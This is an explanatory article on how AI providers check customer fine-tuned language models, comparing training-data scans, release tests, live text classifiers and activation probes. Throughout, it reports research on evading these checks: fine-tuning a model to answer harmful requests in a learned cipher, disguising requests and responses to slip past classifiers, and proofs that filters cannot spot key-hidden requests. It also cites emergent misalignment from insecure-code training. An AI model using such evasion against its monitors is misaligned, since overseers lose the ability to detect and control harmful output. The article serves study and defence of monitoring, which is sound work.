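# Monitoring the outputs and internal activations of customer fine-tuned language models

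## What is a customer fine-tuned model, and where can its provider check it?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Several companies build such models, run them on their own machines and charge other businesses for sending requests to them. Some also sell fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model further on examples the customer supplies. The result is a customer fine-tuned model. The provider is the company that runs the training and hosts the result, and the base model is the model before fine-tuning.

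A provider trains a base model to refuse harmful requests and tests how well the refusals hold before selling access to it. The customer then trains the model further, which can change its behaviour in ways the provider never tested. Providers therefore have reason to monitor the model while it is in use, with tools called runtime monitors. One kind is the text classifier, a separate model that scores requests and responses for harmful content. Another is the activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers that the monitored model computes as it works.

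The choice between a text classifier and an activation probe matters most when a customer has taught the model a code. The classifier then receives only encoded text, while the model has to work out the hidden meaning to answer. Much of the research on these monitors concerns whether a probe can detect that meaning in the model's activations.

### What the customer uploads, and what training changes

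Most reasons for fine-tuning are ordinary. Microsoft's transparency note for its Azure OpenAI models recommends it for setting the tone or format of responses, for narrow skills such as classification, and for saving money by training a smaller model to do a larger one's job. For example, an insurer that wants a chatbot to answer questions about claims in its house style uploads a file of sample conversations, each with a user's message and the response the insurer wants. The file can be short. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and suggests starting with 50, while Microsoft's guide advises hundreds or thousands. The customer can also adjust a few settings, such as the number of passes over the data and how strongly each batch of examples changes the model.

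The model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Microsoft's example, "hamburger" becomes three tokens and "pear" stays one. The model's output depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider's software gives the model the user's message from an example, computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the desired response, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Training increases the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎) over every token t of every response, where x is the message and y the response, and nothing in that sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse requests it used to refuse.

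Changing every weight would leave the provider with a complete new model for each customer. Most services avoid this with a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, who froze the base weights and trained a small add-on, the adapter. A layer of the model multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W₀. With an adapter in place, the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx

where B and A are two thin matrices, and only these two change during training. Suppose W₀ has 12,288 rows and as many columns, the size in GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020. It then holds about 151 million numbers. If the thin side of B and A is 4 wide, the two together hold about 98,000. B starts at zero, so the customer's model begins as an exact copy of the base model and drifts away from it only as training proceeds.

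The saving in storage is what makes the business practical. By the arithmetic of Hu and colleagues, a hundred separately fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would fill 35 terabytes; one base model with a hundred small adapters takes about 354 gigabytes. The provider can also serve many customers from the same machine. *S-LoRA*, a serving system described in 2023|

Some serving systems can serve thousands of adapters from a single machine. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) explains that such systems put requests for different adapters into one batch, run the batch through the shared base weights, and add each adapter's correction to the requests that need it.

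Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, analysed a week of production traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company. The company had more than a thousand adapters in service. For one base model in one region, five adapters drew over 70% of the requests, and each of the rest drew well under 1%. A provider in that position hosts many little-used models, and its staff can hardly study each one by hand.

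### One job, from upload to daily use

The provider first checks the insurer's file before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a page written for the GPT-4 generation of models, describes scanning the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the scan finds such content above a severity threshold, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. The customer cannot change the thresholds.

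This check covers every example the model will learn from and happens early enough to prevent the training. But it cannot detect what the examples are for. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Ayala (2025) complained that a training job had failed because of violent content, although her organisation needed the flagged examples to train a classifier. The check also cannot establish what the model will learn, because examples that look harmless individually may teach something harmful together.

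If the data passes, training runs for minutes or hours and produces a finished model, which gives the provider a second place to check. Microsoft's system holds a simulated conversation with the new model, measures how often it produces harmful content, and blocks deployment if the rate is too high. OpenAI has also run a test at this stage. *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a job log in which the evaluation against usage policies comes right after the model is created.

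A release test examines the model itself, so it can reveal damage that nobody could have guessed from the data. But it only shows how the model responds to the prompts in the test, and a customer may have trained the model to misbehave only on other kinds of prompts. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), which introduced the CIFR benchmark for monitors of fine-tuned models, describes a model that refuses a harmful question in plain English but answers the same question when it is written in a code the model has learned.

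Once the model passes, the insurer receives a name for it and uses that name in its requests, as it would with any other model. The provider can then check each request and response. Microsoft, for example, runs content filters and abuse detection on its service. This is the only stage at which the provider sees the real traffic, including prompts that no tester thought of, and it can still block a response before it reaches anyone. But the checks must be fast and affordable, and the provider often doesn't know who is typing, because the account belongs to the insurer. It also can't see what people do with a response after it leaves the service.

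OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning to new jobs on January 6, 2027, but existing fine-tuned models will keep running until the company retires their base models. Those models will still need monitoring after customers have submitted their last training datasets.

### Layers and activations

While a model runs, its provider can check its activations as well as its text. A language model is a stack of layers. Each token enters the first layer as a long list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from that token's numbers and those of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token. The lists in between are the activations. In GPT-3, each list has 12,288 entries, so a request of 500 tokens produces about six million numbers at every layer.

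A model uses the same weights for every request but computes new activations each time, which depend on the text. Because each layer draws on earlier tokens, the activations at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. The CIFR probe takes only these last-token activations, from one chosen layer, and turns them into a single score between 0 and 1.

An adapter also changes the activations. The change starts at the first layer where the adapter adds its correction BAx, and every later layer works on the altered values. The same sentence can therefore produce different activations when two customers send it to the same base model through different adapters. A probe trained on the base model may receive activations unlike those in its training data.

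A provider can read a model's activations only if it runs the model. Microsoft tells customers of one of its hosted services that they cannot download the models they fine-tune there. Those models run on machines the provider controls, so its software can copy the activations as they are computed. Anyone who downloads a model from Microsoft's catalogue, however, chooses where to run it. When someone runs a model with released weights on their own hardware, they could attach a probe but have no obligation to, and the company that made the model receives neither the activations nor the text.

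### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

Text classifiers and probes both return a score, and the provider has to decide how high a score must be before it acts. That cut-off is the threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases at or above it, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases at or above it. Suppose a monitor scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, with these invented results:

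| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Threshold at the bottom of the row | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 60 | 1 | 0.9 | 60% | 1% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 30 | 9 | 0.5 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 to just under 0.5 | 8 | 30 | 0.1 | 98% | 40% |
| under 0.1 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold at 0.9, the monitor catches 60 harmful requests and wrongly flags one honest user. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches 30 more harmful requests but adds nine false alarms, so the provider has changed the trade-off without improving the monitor. A true positive rate (TPR) reported without its false positive rate (FPR) is therefore close to meaningless, since a monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 100%.

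Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on the threshold, so they use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The table contains 10,000 such pairs. The harmful case is in a higher row in 9,120 of them, and the two cases share a row in 690. Counting each shared row as half a win gives 9,465 out of 10,000, an AUROC of about 0.95. Random scoring would give about 0.5.

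Even with an AUROC of 0.95, this monitor misses 40 of the 100 harmful requests if the provider tolerates only 1% false alarms. Real traffic is mostly harmless, unlike the even split in the table, so a provider will usually need to consider how the monitor performs at low FPRs. CIFR's false alarms were measured on harmless requests to models with benign fine-tuning, where they would affect honest customers.

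### Whom the provider is watching for

The most troublesome case is a customer with harmful aims, who writes the dataset, picks some of the training settings and knows what it wants to hide. Such a customer may need very little data. A policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) summarises 2023 experiments in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model then complied with requests for malware and hate speech. The model and the price are out of date, but the experiments show that the size of an upload is a poor guide to its danger. If the training itself taught the model a code, this kind of customer is the likely suspect, because nobody else controls the training.

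An honest customer can make a model less safe without meaning to. The paper behind the Stanford brief is titled *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* The insurer's sample conversations reward helpful answers about claims and contain no refusals, so the model may become more likely to answer any request, including harmful ones. Because nobody is hiding anything, a harmful response would appear in ordinary words, and a text classifier would have a fair chance of catching it.

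An end user can also misuse an honest customer's model. For instance, a visitor to the insurer's website might try to get instructions for fraud out of the claims chatbot. The insurer's dataset is clean and its model may have passed the release test, so the provider can find this person only by checking the model's traffic. Shutting down the model in response would punish the insurer for the visitor's misuse.

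## What do providers check today, and why is screening the training data not enough?

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon host models that customers can fine-tune, and all four publish documents about their safety checks. Microsoft and OpenAI give the most detail on what happens before a fine-tuned model goes into service. Amazon has explicitly mentioned running classifiers on live traffic from fine-tuned models. None of the four says in these documents that it runs activation probes on fine-tuned models.

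### Checks before release

Microsoft has the most complete written procedure, with both a data scan and a simulated conversation. It doesn't charge customers for a job that fails either check. Microsoft doesn't store the training data in connection with the evaluations, and it logs only whether the model is deployable. This protects the customer's privacy, but if Microsoft's staff later learn of a new way to hide harmful material in a dataset, the evaluation records won't help them find past cases.

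Under its published procedure, OpenAI starts checking after training. It tests the finished model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, sexual content involving minors, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if it fails too many examples in any one category. OpenAI then tells the customer which categories the model failed, and an honest customer can use that information to repair the dataset.

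The same guide does not mention a check of the uploaded file, but customers have evidently run into one. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the service had rejected training files for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini as unsafe, although the customer considered the content entirely within policy. Another post in the thread described datasets that pass and then fail a month later. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer made a similar complaint about the release test. After retraining GPT-4.1 mini on an old dataset with the same random seed and settings, the customer got a model that failed where its predecessor had passed. According to a reply, OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Outsiders can't verify what was in any of these files, but the posts suggest that the standard for acceptable data has changed without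 notice, and OpenAI's guide does not explain what that standard is.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), offers its own and other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions a safety test of fine-tuned models only in connection with billing. Customers may have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests find responses that conflict with the model developer's licence terms or policies. AWS does not describe the tests.

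In its overview of fine-tuning for Gemini models, Google Cloud describes neither a safety scan of the dataset nor a safety test that the finished model must pass. It offers an evaluation, but the customer decides whether to run it and what to measure. The sample code in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* scores the model's fluency. Google may well run safety checks that it leaves out of its instructions to developers. If it does, software must do nearly all the checking, because a single dataset for Gemini 2.5 Flash can hold 10 million text examples.

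In these documents, none of the four companies publishes threshold values, release-test prompts or error rates. An outsider therefore can't work out the TPR or FPR of any check, or tell a strict check from a lax one.

### Filters on live traffic

By default, Microsoft's text filters score both prompts and responses for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and act at medium severity. Another filter looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Microsoft applies these defaults to all its hosted OpenAI models except the speech recogniser Whisper, so they should cover fine-tuned language models too. Customers can't change the thresholds of the pre-release checks, but they can reconfigure these filters under conditions that Microsoft sets out separately. This helps honest businesses with unusual needs, but it could also let a customer with harmful aims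 weaken the filters.

Microsoft also runs abuse detection models, and in its transparency note it tells customers to monitor and audit what their fine-tuned models produce.

Amazon has made the most direct statement about fine-tuned models. In June 2026 AWS wrote that it may run classifiers on the inputs and outputs of models customised through Bedrock, and that it uses the results to look for recurring behaviour as well as single violations. The wording leaves open how often it does this. A later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, on its European documentation site, no longer has the sentence about fine-tuned models. The change could be regional or editorial, and it is not evidence that AWS has stopped.

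AWS makes a firmer statement about Nova Forge, its programme for customers who build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. It says in *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* that automated classifiers check these models once a customer deploys them, and that no person reviews the inputs or outputs.

Google's default protection for Gemini includes filters that customers cannot configure, according to Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*. Customers can add Model Armor, a product that screens for harmful content, malware, leaks of sensitive data and attempts to manipulate the model. Google also monitors for abuse with automated safety classifiers that cover its generative AI services, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. Those services seem to include fine-tuned Gemini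 models, although Google doesn't mention them.

OpenAI's fine-tuning guide stops at the release test and does not cover monitoring afterwards.

These documents give only slight clues about whether providers use activation probes. AWS defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs, which describes a text classifier. Google doesn't define what its safety classifiers take as input, so they could include a probe, but Google gives no sign that they do. AI companies have described probes on their own models, and a provider that ran one on customers' models might prefer not to advertise it, so the lack of a statement is weak evidence that no such probe exists. Without such a statement, customers and regulators can't tell from public documents whether anyone is checking the internal states of these models, or how well.

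### What the provider may keep, and who may read it

A live filter has to decide within moments. An investigator has more time and might notice, by comparing hundreds of requests, that one customer's traffic is in a code. This is possible only if the provider has kept the traffic and lets someone read it. Google's terms on this depend on the model and the customer's contract, while Amazon's depend mainly on the model. AWS's *Data retention* explains that AWS staff read customers' content only where the model's developer requires human review.

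| Service and model | What the provider may keep | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts, for up to 90 days, when a classifier detects suspicious activity; customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default | Authorised Google staff |
| Google Cloud, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment | Google staff, for flagged prompts; customers with a Master Agreement are exempt by default |
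| Google Cloud, models from Anthropic and OpenAI that Google designates as "Advanced AI" | All prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Authorised Google staff, for flagged prompts |
| AWS, most OpenAI models | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Automated systems |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, for up to 30 days | AWS staff, for flagged traffic |
| AWS, Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody |

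How much a provider keeps seems to depend on how capable or sensitive it considers the model. No row of the table depends on whether a customer has altered the model. For most of its own models, Google may log only the prompts, so its investigators would have no stored response to examine. Some customers can also negotiate further exemptions. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*, for example, explains that customers subject to its logging rules can ask to be excused from them.

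OpenAI's fine-tuning guide and Microsoft's pages on the safety of fine-tuning give no comparable terms for live traffic.

A probe can score a request as the model processes it, so it needs no stored text and could in principle run even for a customer with zero data retention. But if it raised an alarm for such a customer, nobody could reread the conversation to check whether the alarm was right.

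Google's privacy terms could make it harder to retrain activation probes on customer traffic, which is the obvious fix if probes trained on the base model lose accuracy on fine-tuned models. Google promises not to use the prompts it logs for abuse monitoring to train any AI or machine-learning model, and it makes a similar promise about customer data in general unless the customer agrees. An activation probe is a small machine-learning model, so on a plain reading, Google would need a customer's permission before retraining a probe on that customer's traffic.

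### OpenAI stops training while Microsoft carries on

OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists three steps for ending new fine-tuning jobs. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On July 2, it closed fine-tuning to organisations that had sent no request to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The last step is the end of new jobs on January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models keep running until their base models retire. OpenAI plans to remove fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and two older models on October 23, 2026. As of August 2026, it had set no retirement date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini, which active customers could still fine-tune. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns force it to move faster. Fine-tuned versions of those two models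 should therefore outlast the January closure.

After training, OpenAI could repeat the release test on such a model, but its guide doesn't say that it does. If it doesn't, OpenAI's only remaining checks are those on live traffic. OpenAI also advises customers to evaluate their fine-tuned models themselves, but it is shutting down Evals, its platform for doing so, on November 30, 2026, and directs them to another tool, Promptfoo.

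By contrast, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, announced that existing customers could keep training those two models until at least the end of September 2026. (The post gives the date as September 31.) Customers can keep the resulting models in service until March 31, 2027. According to the post, hundreds of customers have run trillions of tokens through their models.

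When Microsoft retires a GPT-4.1 base model, it will stop fine-tuning that model but keep customers' fine-tuned versions running for another year. Microsoft would then need to maintain any monitor it had built for the base model for that year too.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

In the 2023 paper behind the Stanford policy brief, Qi, Zeng and colleagues also measured how much harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers in which a scan for violence or hate would have flagged little. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after the training. The share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2, a small model from Meta.

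The effect has persisted in later models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, again found that models lost some of their safety training when the new data contained nothing harmful. They also found that the measured loss varied surprisingly with trivial changes to the training set-up and with chance. If a provider relies on one release test per model, a model may therefore pass partly by chance.

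A dataset can also be objectionable in a way the screen doesn't cover. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when they instead used a dataset in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

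A screener would have difficulty telling the two datasets apart. Microsoft's categories of violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm don't cover faulty code. A scanner that looked for faulty code would have flagged both datasets, although only one produced the harmful model. To flag only that one, the screener would have had to predict what the model would learn from the examples about how it should behave.

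Honest customers may not know to look for any of this. Microsoft warns that a fine-tuned model may absorb stereotypes from its data, get worse at tasks outside its specialty, repeat its training examples word for word and become harder to explain. Microsoft's list of risks doesn't mention weaker refusals.

A release test may also miss such damage if its prompts differ from the customer's. Microsoft advises customers to send a fine-tuned model the same system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) that they used in training, because without it the model may go back to behaving like the base model. A test that omitted the message could therefore measure behaviour close to the base model's. Microsoft doesn't say whether its simulated conversation includes the message.

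### Some data has a meaning the screener cannot read

A customer can also use training examples that each look harmless to teach a model to handle harmful requests in an encoded form, as *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi, Wei et al., 2024) showed.

If a provider rejected all training data that its screener couldn't understand, it would turn away some of the customers with the best reason to fine-tune. Google Cloud recommends fine-tuning particularly for specialised uses whose language or content differs a lot from the model's original training data. A general-purpose classifier might be unable to interpret a manufacturer's part numbers, a laboratory's shorthand or a company's private file format.

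Running the same kind of classifier on live traffic helps catch harmful exchanges when fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, because those exchanges are in plain words. If the exchanges are in a code, the classifier can't read them any better than it could read the coded training data. Coded exchanges are therefore the main reason to check activations.

### What the earlier checks do better

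The earlier checks are still useful because a model that fails its release test never answers a harmful request from a user. A monitor on live traffic can match this only if it scores each response before the user receives it. Analysis of stored traffic, such as the offline detection that AWS runs on flagged requests, can lead to a suspended account, but only after the user has received the response.

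The provider also pays for the earlier checks once per job, while a runtime monitor adds a cost to every request. A release test of 1,000 prompts costs the same whether the model goes on to answer 500 requests or five million. For a busy model, the test costs less than monitoring would, but a provider might spend more on testing a little-used model than it would ever have spent on monitoring it. Most of the thousand-odd adapters in the production traffic that Jaiswal and colleagues analysed were little used.

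The earlier checks also intrude less on privacy. The provider has to process the training file anyway, and it can test the finished model with its own prompts, so neither check requires it to read conversations between the insurer and its policyholders. When a customer's contract forbids the provider to log traffic, these may be the only stages at which it can examine evidence without time pressure. A screener can also look for patterns across thousands of training examples, while a filter that scores one request at a time has much less information to use.

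But mistakes do more damage at this stage. Ayala's organisation lost an entire training job to a false alarm, whereas a false alarm on live traffic would typically have blocked a single response.

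## What can a text classifier see in a fine-tuned model's outputs?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of how it builds the text classifiers that guard its own models against requests for help with weapons. A provider could run the same kind of classifier on a customer's model.

### From written rules to a score for every token

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts with a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. It lists forbidden subjects, such as buying or purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted subjects, some of which sound similar, such as high-school chemistry or common medications. Including examples of permitted subjects in the training data taught the classifiers where the boundary lies and made them over 40% more robust.

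Sharma and colleagues then turned the rules into training data. They used a model without safety training to write requests on each subject, along with harmful and harmless responses, and a second model to remove any refusals. They created more examples by translating and rephrasing these and combining them with known jailbreaks. After adding ordinary conversations, they fine-tuned a language model to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

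The classifier covers only the dangers described in its rules, so to cover a new one, the provider edits the rules and repeats the process. The team's chemical-weapons classifier was not trained to recognise a plan for a bank robbery, and it would probably not flag a visitor who asked the insurer's chatbot for help with fraud.

Users expect to see a response as the model writes it, so the classifier can't wait for the last word. After each token t, the response classifier gives a probability sₜ that the complete response will be harmful. If that probability passes the threshold, the service stops the response. A later, lower score can't undo the stop, so in practice the highest score so far decides the outcome. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by using the prediction

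pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Training initially uses the classifier's score at every token and gradually shifts to the running maximum, which matches how the service uses the classifier. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token contributes to learning.

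A response might still reveal something dangerous before its score gets high enough for the classifier to stop it. To measure this, the team took 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, cut off the blocked ones where the response classifier would have stopped them, and had a language model check the remaining text. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. The surrounding software can also fail, as it did during a public test when a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

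### Request, response or both

| Design | What it reads | When it can act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | The request | Before the model responds | A harmful response to a request that looks innocent |
| Response classifier | The response so far | While the model responds | A response that makes sense only alongside the request |
| Exchange classifier | The request, then the request and the response so far | Before and while the model responds | A meaning that neither text reveals |

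Anthropic's first system paired a request classifier with a response classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried it on a sample of prompts that testers had written to get past the safeguards. With safety training alone, the model gave a sufficiently detailed harmful answer to about 14% of them. The request classifier cut this to 2%, and both classifiers together cut it to 0.5%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could spread a harmful request through harmless material so that the request classifier did not recognise it. They could also get the model to disguise its response, sometimes so thoroughly that no one could interpret it without the request. These attacks made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2%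 to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. The wide gap between these results suggested to Cunningham and colleagues that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

Anthropic therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which scores the request, then scores the response in batches of tokens with the request as context. Anthropic found that its existing request classifier could do this without extra training.

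### How much better the exchange classifier was

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two systems by red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers looked for a single method that would make the guarded model answer all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The most successful testers could earn $25,000 or more, depending on the campaign. A language model graded each answer against a checklist drawn from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it got at least half the unguarded model's score, and a method that produced passing answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

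| | Request and response classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Methods that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Average reported time to find such a method | 27 hours | 100 hours |
| Share of production queries refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. The rates in the table are consistent with this, but the counts are small. If every query to either system had been equally likely to expose a vulnerability, the exchange classifier would have accounted for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. A later system, which used exchange classifiers in a two-stage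 arrangement that needed less compute, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. This is almost the same rate as the exchange classifier's, which makes the improvement more credible, although the team had changed some of the questions and rewards by then.

The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old system and Claude Opus 4 in the new one, though Cunningham and colleagues consider this difference unimportant. The exchange classifier used a larger model than the one that scored responses in the old system, so some of the gain may have come from size rather than from the change in what the classifier could see.

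The exchange classifier achieved its result without refusing more queries. The team set both it and the old system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On real traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as many queries as the old system. Anthropic's final system in the paper, which adds an activation probe, refused 0.05%.

### What changes when the customer can train the model

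Fine-tuning changes the customer's model but not the classifier's weights, so the customer can't make the classifier more lenient through its choice of training examples. The provider can also use one classifier for every customer. Because the classifier works from text, it requires no change to the training of the models it monitors, as Sharma and colleagues point out, and the provider can update it without retraining them.

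But a shared classifier's mistakes also affect every customer, some more than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test, but 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such errors. If a provider serves both the insurer and a chemical manufacturer, an average false-positive rate could hide a large difference between the two customers' rates.

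The red-teaming results don't transfer directly to fine-tuned models. Anthropic's testers could only send prompts to the models, so they had to explain any unfamiliar code in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues trained their request classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, and an exchange classifier can use such an explanation to interpret the response. A customer who teaches the code through fine-tuning doesn't need to explain it in the conversation. The request and response can then both be in code, and reading them together may just give the classifier more text it can't interpret.

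### Why the text may not contain the answer

A classifier must give identical texts identical scores. Suppose a customer has taught the insurer's model to use routine notes about damaged roofs to stand for something harmful. The classifier receives the same characters as it would from an honest note. Training the classifier on more data about weapons won't help, because a coded note differs from an honest one only in the meaning the customer assigned to it.

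Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) turned this argument into a theorem in *LLM Censorship*. If the recipient can reverse a transformation, such as encryption, then the transformed version of a forbidden text conveys the same content, so a consistent rule must forbid it too. For any text the provider would like to allow, some reversible transformation turns a forbidden text into it. If the provider doesn't know which transformations the recipient can reverse, it can't rule that one out, so it must also forbid the text it wanted to allow. The only consistent policies are therefore to allow every text or none.

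The proof assumes that the model can apply any transformation the user chooses. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models make mistakes when asked to do this, and that attackers often don't know which texts a provider allows, so they can't tailor a transformation to fit them.

The theorem also sets a very high standard, since it asks whether the provider can be certain that a text is harmless. A provider would usually settle for good odds. By Bayes' rule,

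odds of harm given the text = prior odds of harm × P(text | harmful) / P(text | harmless)

If a code produces scrambled characters that honest users almost never send, the fraction on the right is large, which justifies flagging the text. If the encoded text resembles honest traffic, the fraction is close to 1, and reading the text barely changes the odds.

A classifier without the code can therefore detect only that a text looks odd, and some encoded texts look ordinary. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifiers to flag unintelligible text and any use of a cipher, whatever it hides, but to pass a conversation that seems innocent, even though it could in principle conceal something. That is reasonable, since a classifier that flagged every text that could hide something would have to flag everything.

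Flagging odd text also works less well for fine-tuned models than for a public chatbot. Some customers' data is full of part numbers or laboratory shorthand, which raises P(text | harmless) and makes the same strange characters weaker evidence of harm.

### Could a stronger classifier break the code?

A classifier could decode some outputs without seeing the request. Cunningham and colleagues note that many disguises, including standard computer encodings, can be read this way. Simple letter substitution also preserves the language's patterns, which a capable model may be able to use to decode the text. If a classifier can recover the message, it can judge the content directly, and the information argument no longer applies.

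The provider also has the customer's training file. If the file contains examples of the code, a classifier trained on it might learn the code as the customer's model did. But the provider would then need a separate classifier, or at least separate instructions, for each customer, losing much of the convenience of a shared one. It would also have to find the relevant examples in a dataset designed to look harmless.

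Greater intelligence doesn't help a classifier that lacks the time or the key to decode a text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies both problems with tools from cryptography. One of its proofs uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A model that has time to solve the puzzle can read a request hidden inside it, but a significantly faster filter can't tell that the request is there.

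A provider could avoid this result by running a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the provider would then have to ensure that the filter itself was safe, and would have little reason to keep using the original model. Providers also have practical reasons to use filters that need little compute. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes filters that must quickly accept or reject a text after a fairly shallow analysis, while the model may reason at much greater length.

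Another proof allows the filter far more computing time. If the model and a malicious user share a secret key, no filter whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem can distinguish that user's requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Ball and colleagues say such cooperation may be uncommon. It could arise through fine-tuning, because the customer can train the model on information that the provider's classifier lacks.

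Response filters have a similar limit. Ball and colleagues prove that for any model there is another, with a similar running time, whose harmful responses no efficient filter can distinguish from the original model's responses, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

These proofs show that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct may behave in contrived ways. For the result about responses, they construct the standard of harm along with the model. The proofs therefore don't show that customers can fine-tune today's models to do any of this. The experiments in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* suggest that learning a strong code was still difficult in 2025. The team dropped two stronger ciphers from its benchmark because the fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 70B, couldn't produce harmful responses in them. The team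 expects later models to learn harder codes.

A customer needs only a code that gets past the classifier in use, not unbreakable encryption. *Trojan-Speak*, a 2026 paper that tested Anthropic's classifiers, concludes that text classifiers alone are not enough once an adversary can fine-tune the model.

Ball and colleagues conclude that no filter outside a model's internals can guarantee safety. This gives providers a reason to look at activations, but it doesn't prove that a monitor with access to them would succeed.

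### Asking a general model to judge

Instead of training a classifier, a provider can prompt a capable general model to judge each exchange. The customer cannot influence this model either. The provider can change the prompt within minutes, and a large general model may recognise jargon or codes that a small classifier was not trained on.

Sharma and colleagues tested this approach by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways, with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, and with instructions plus 32 examples. Their trained classifiers, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked more jailbreaks and added fewer refusals on real traffic than any of the three. In a separate test, the general model improved as it received more examples, but each example added to the text it had to process for every judgement. The approach was also hard to combine with scoring a response token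 by token.

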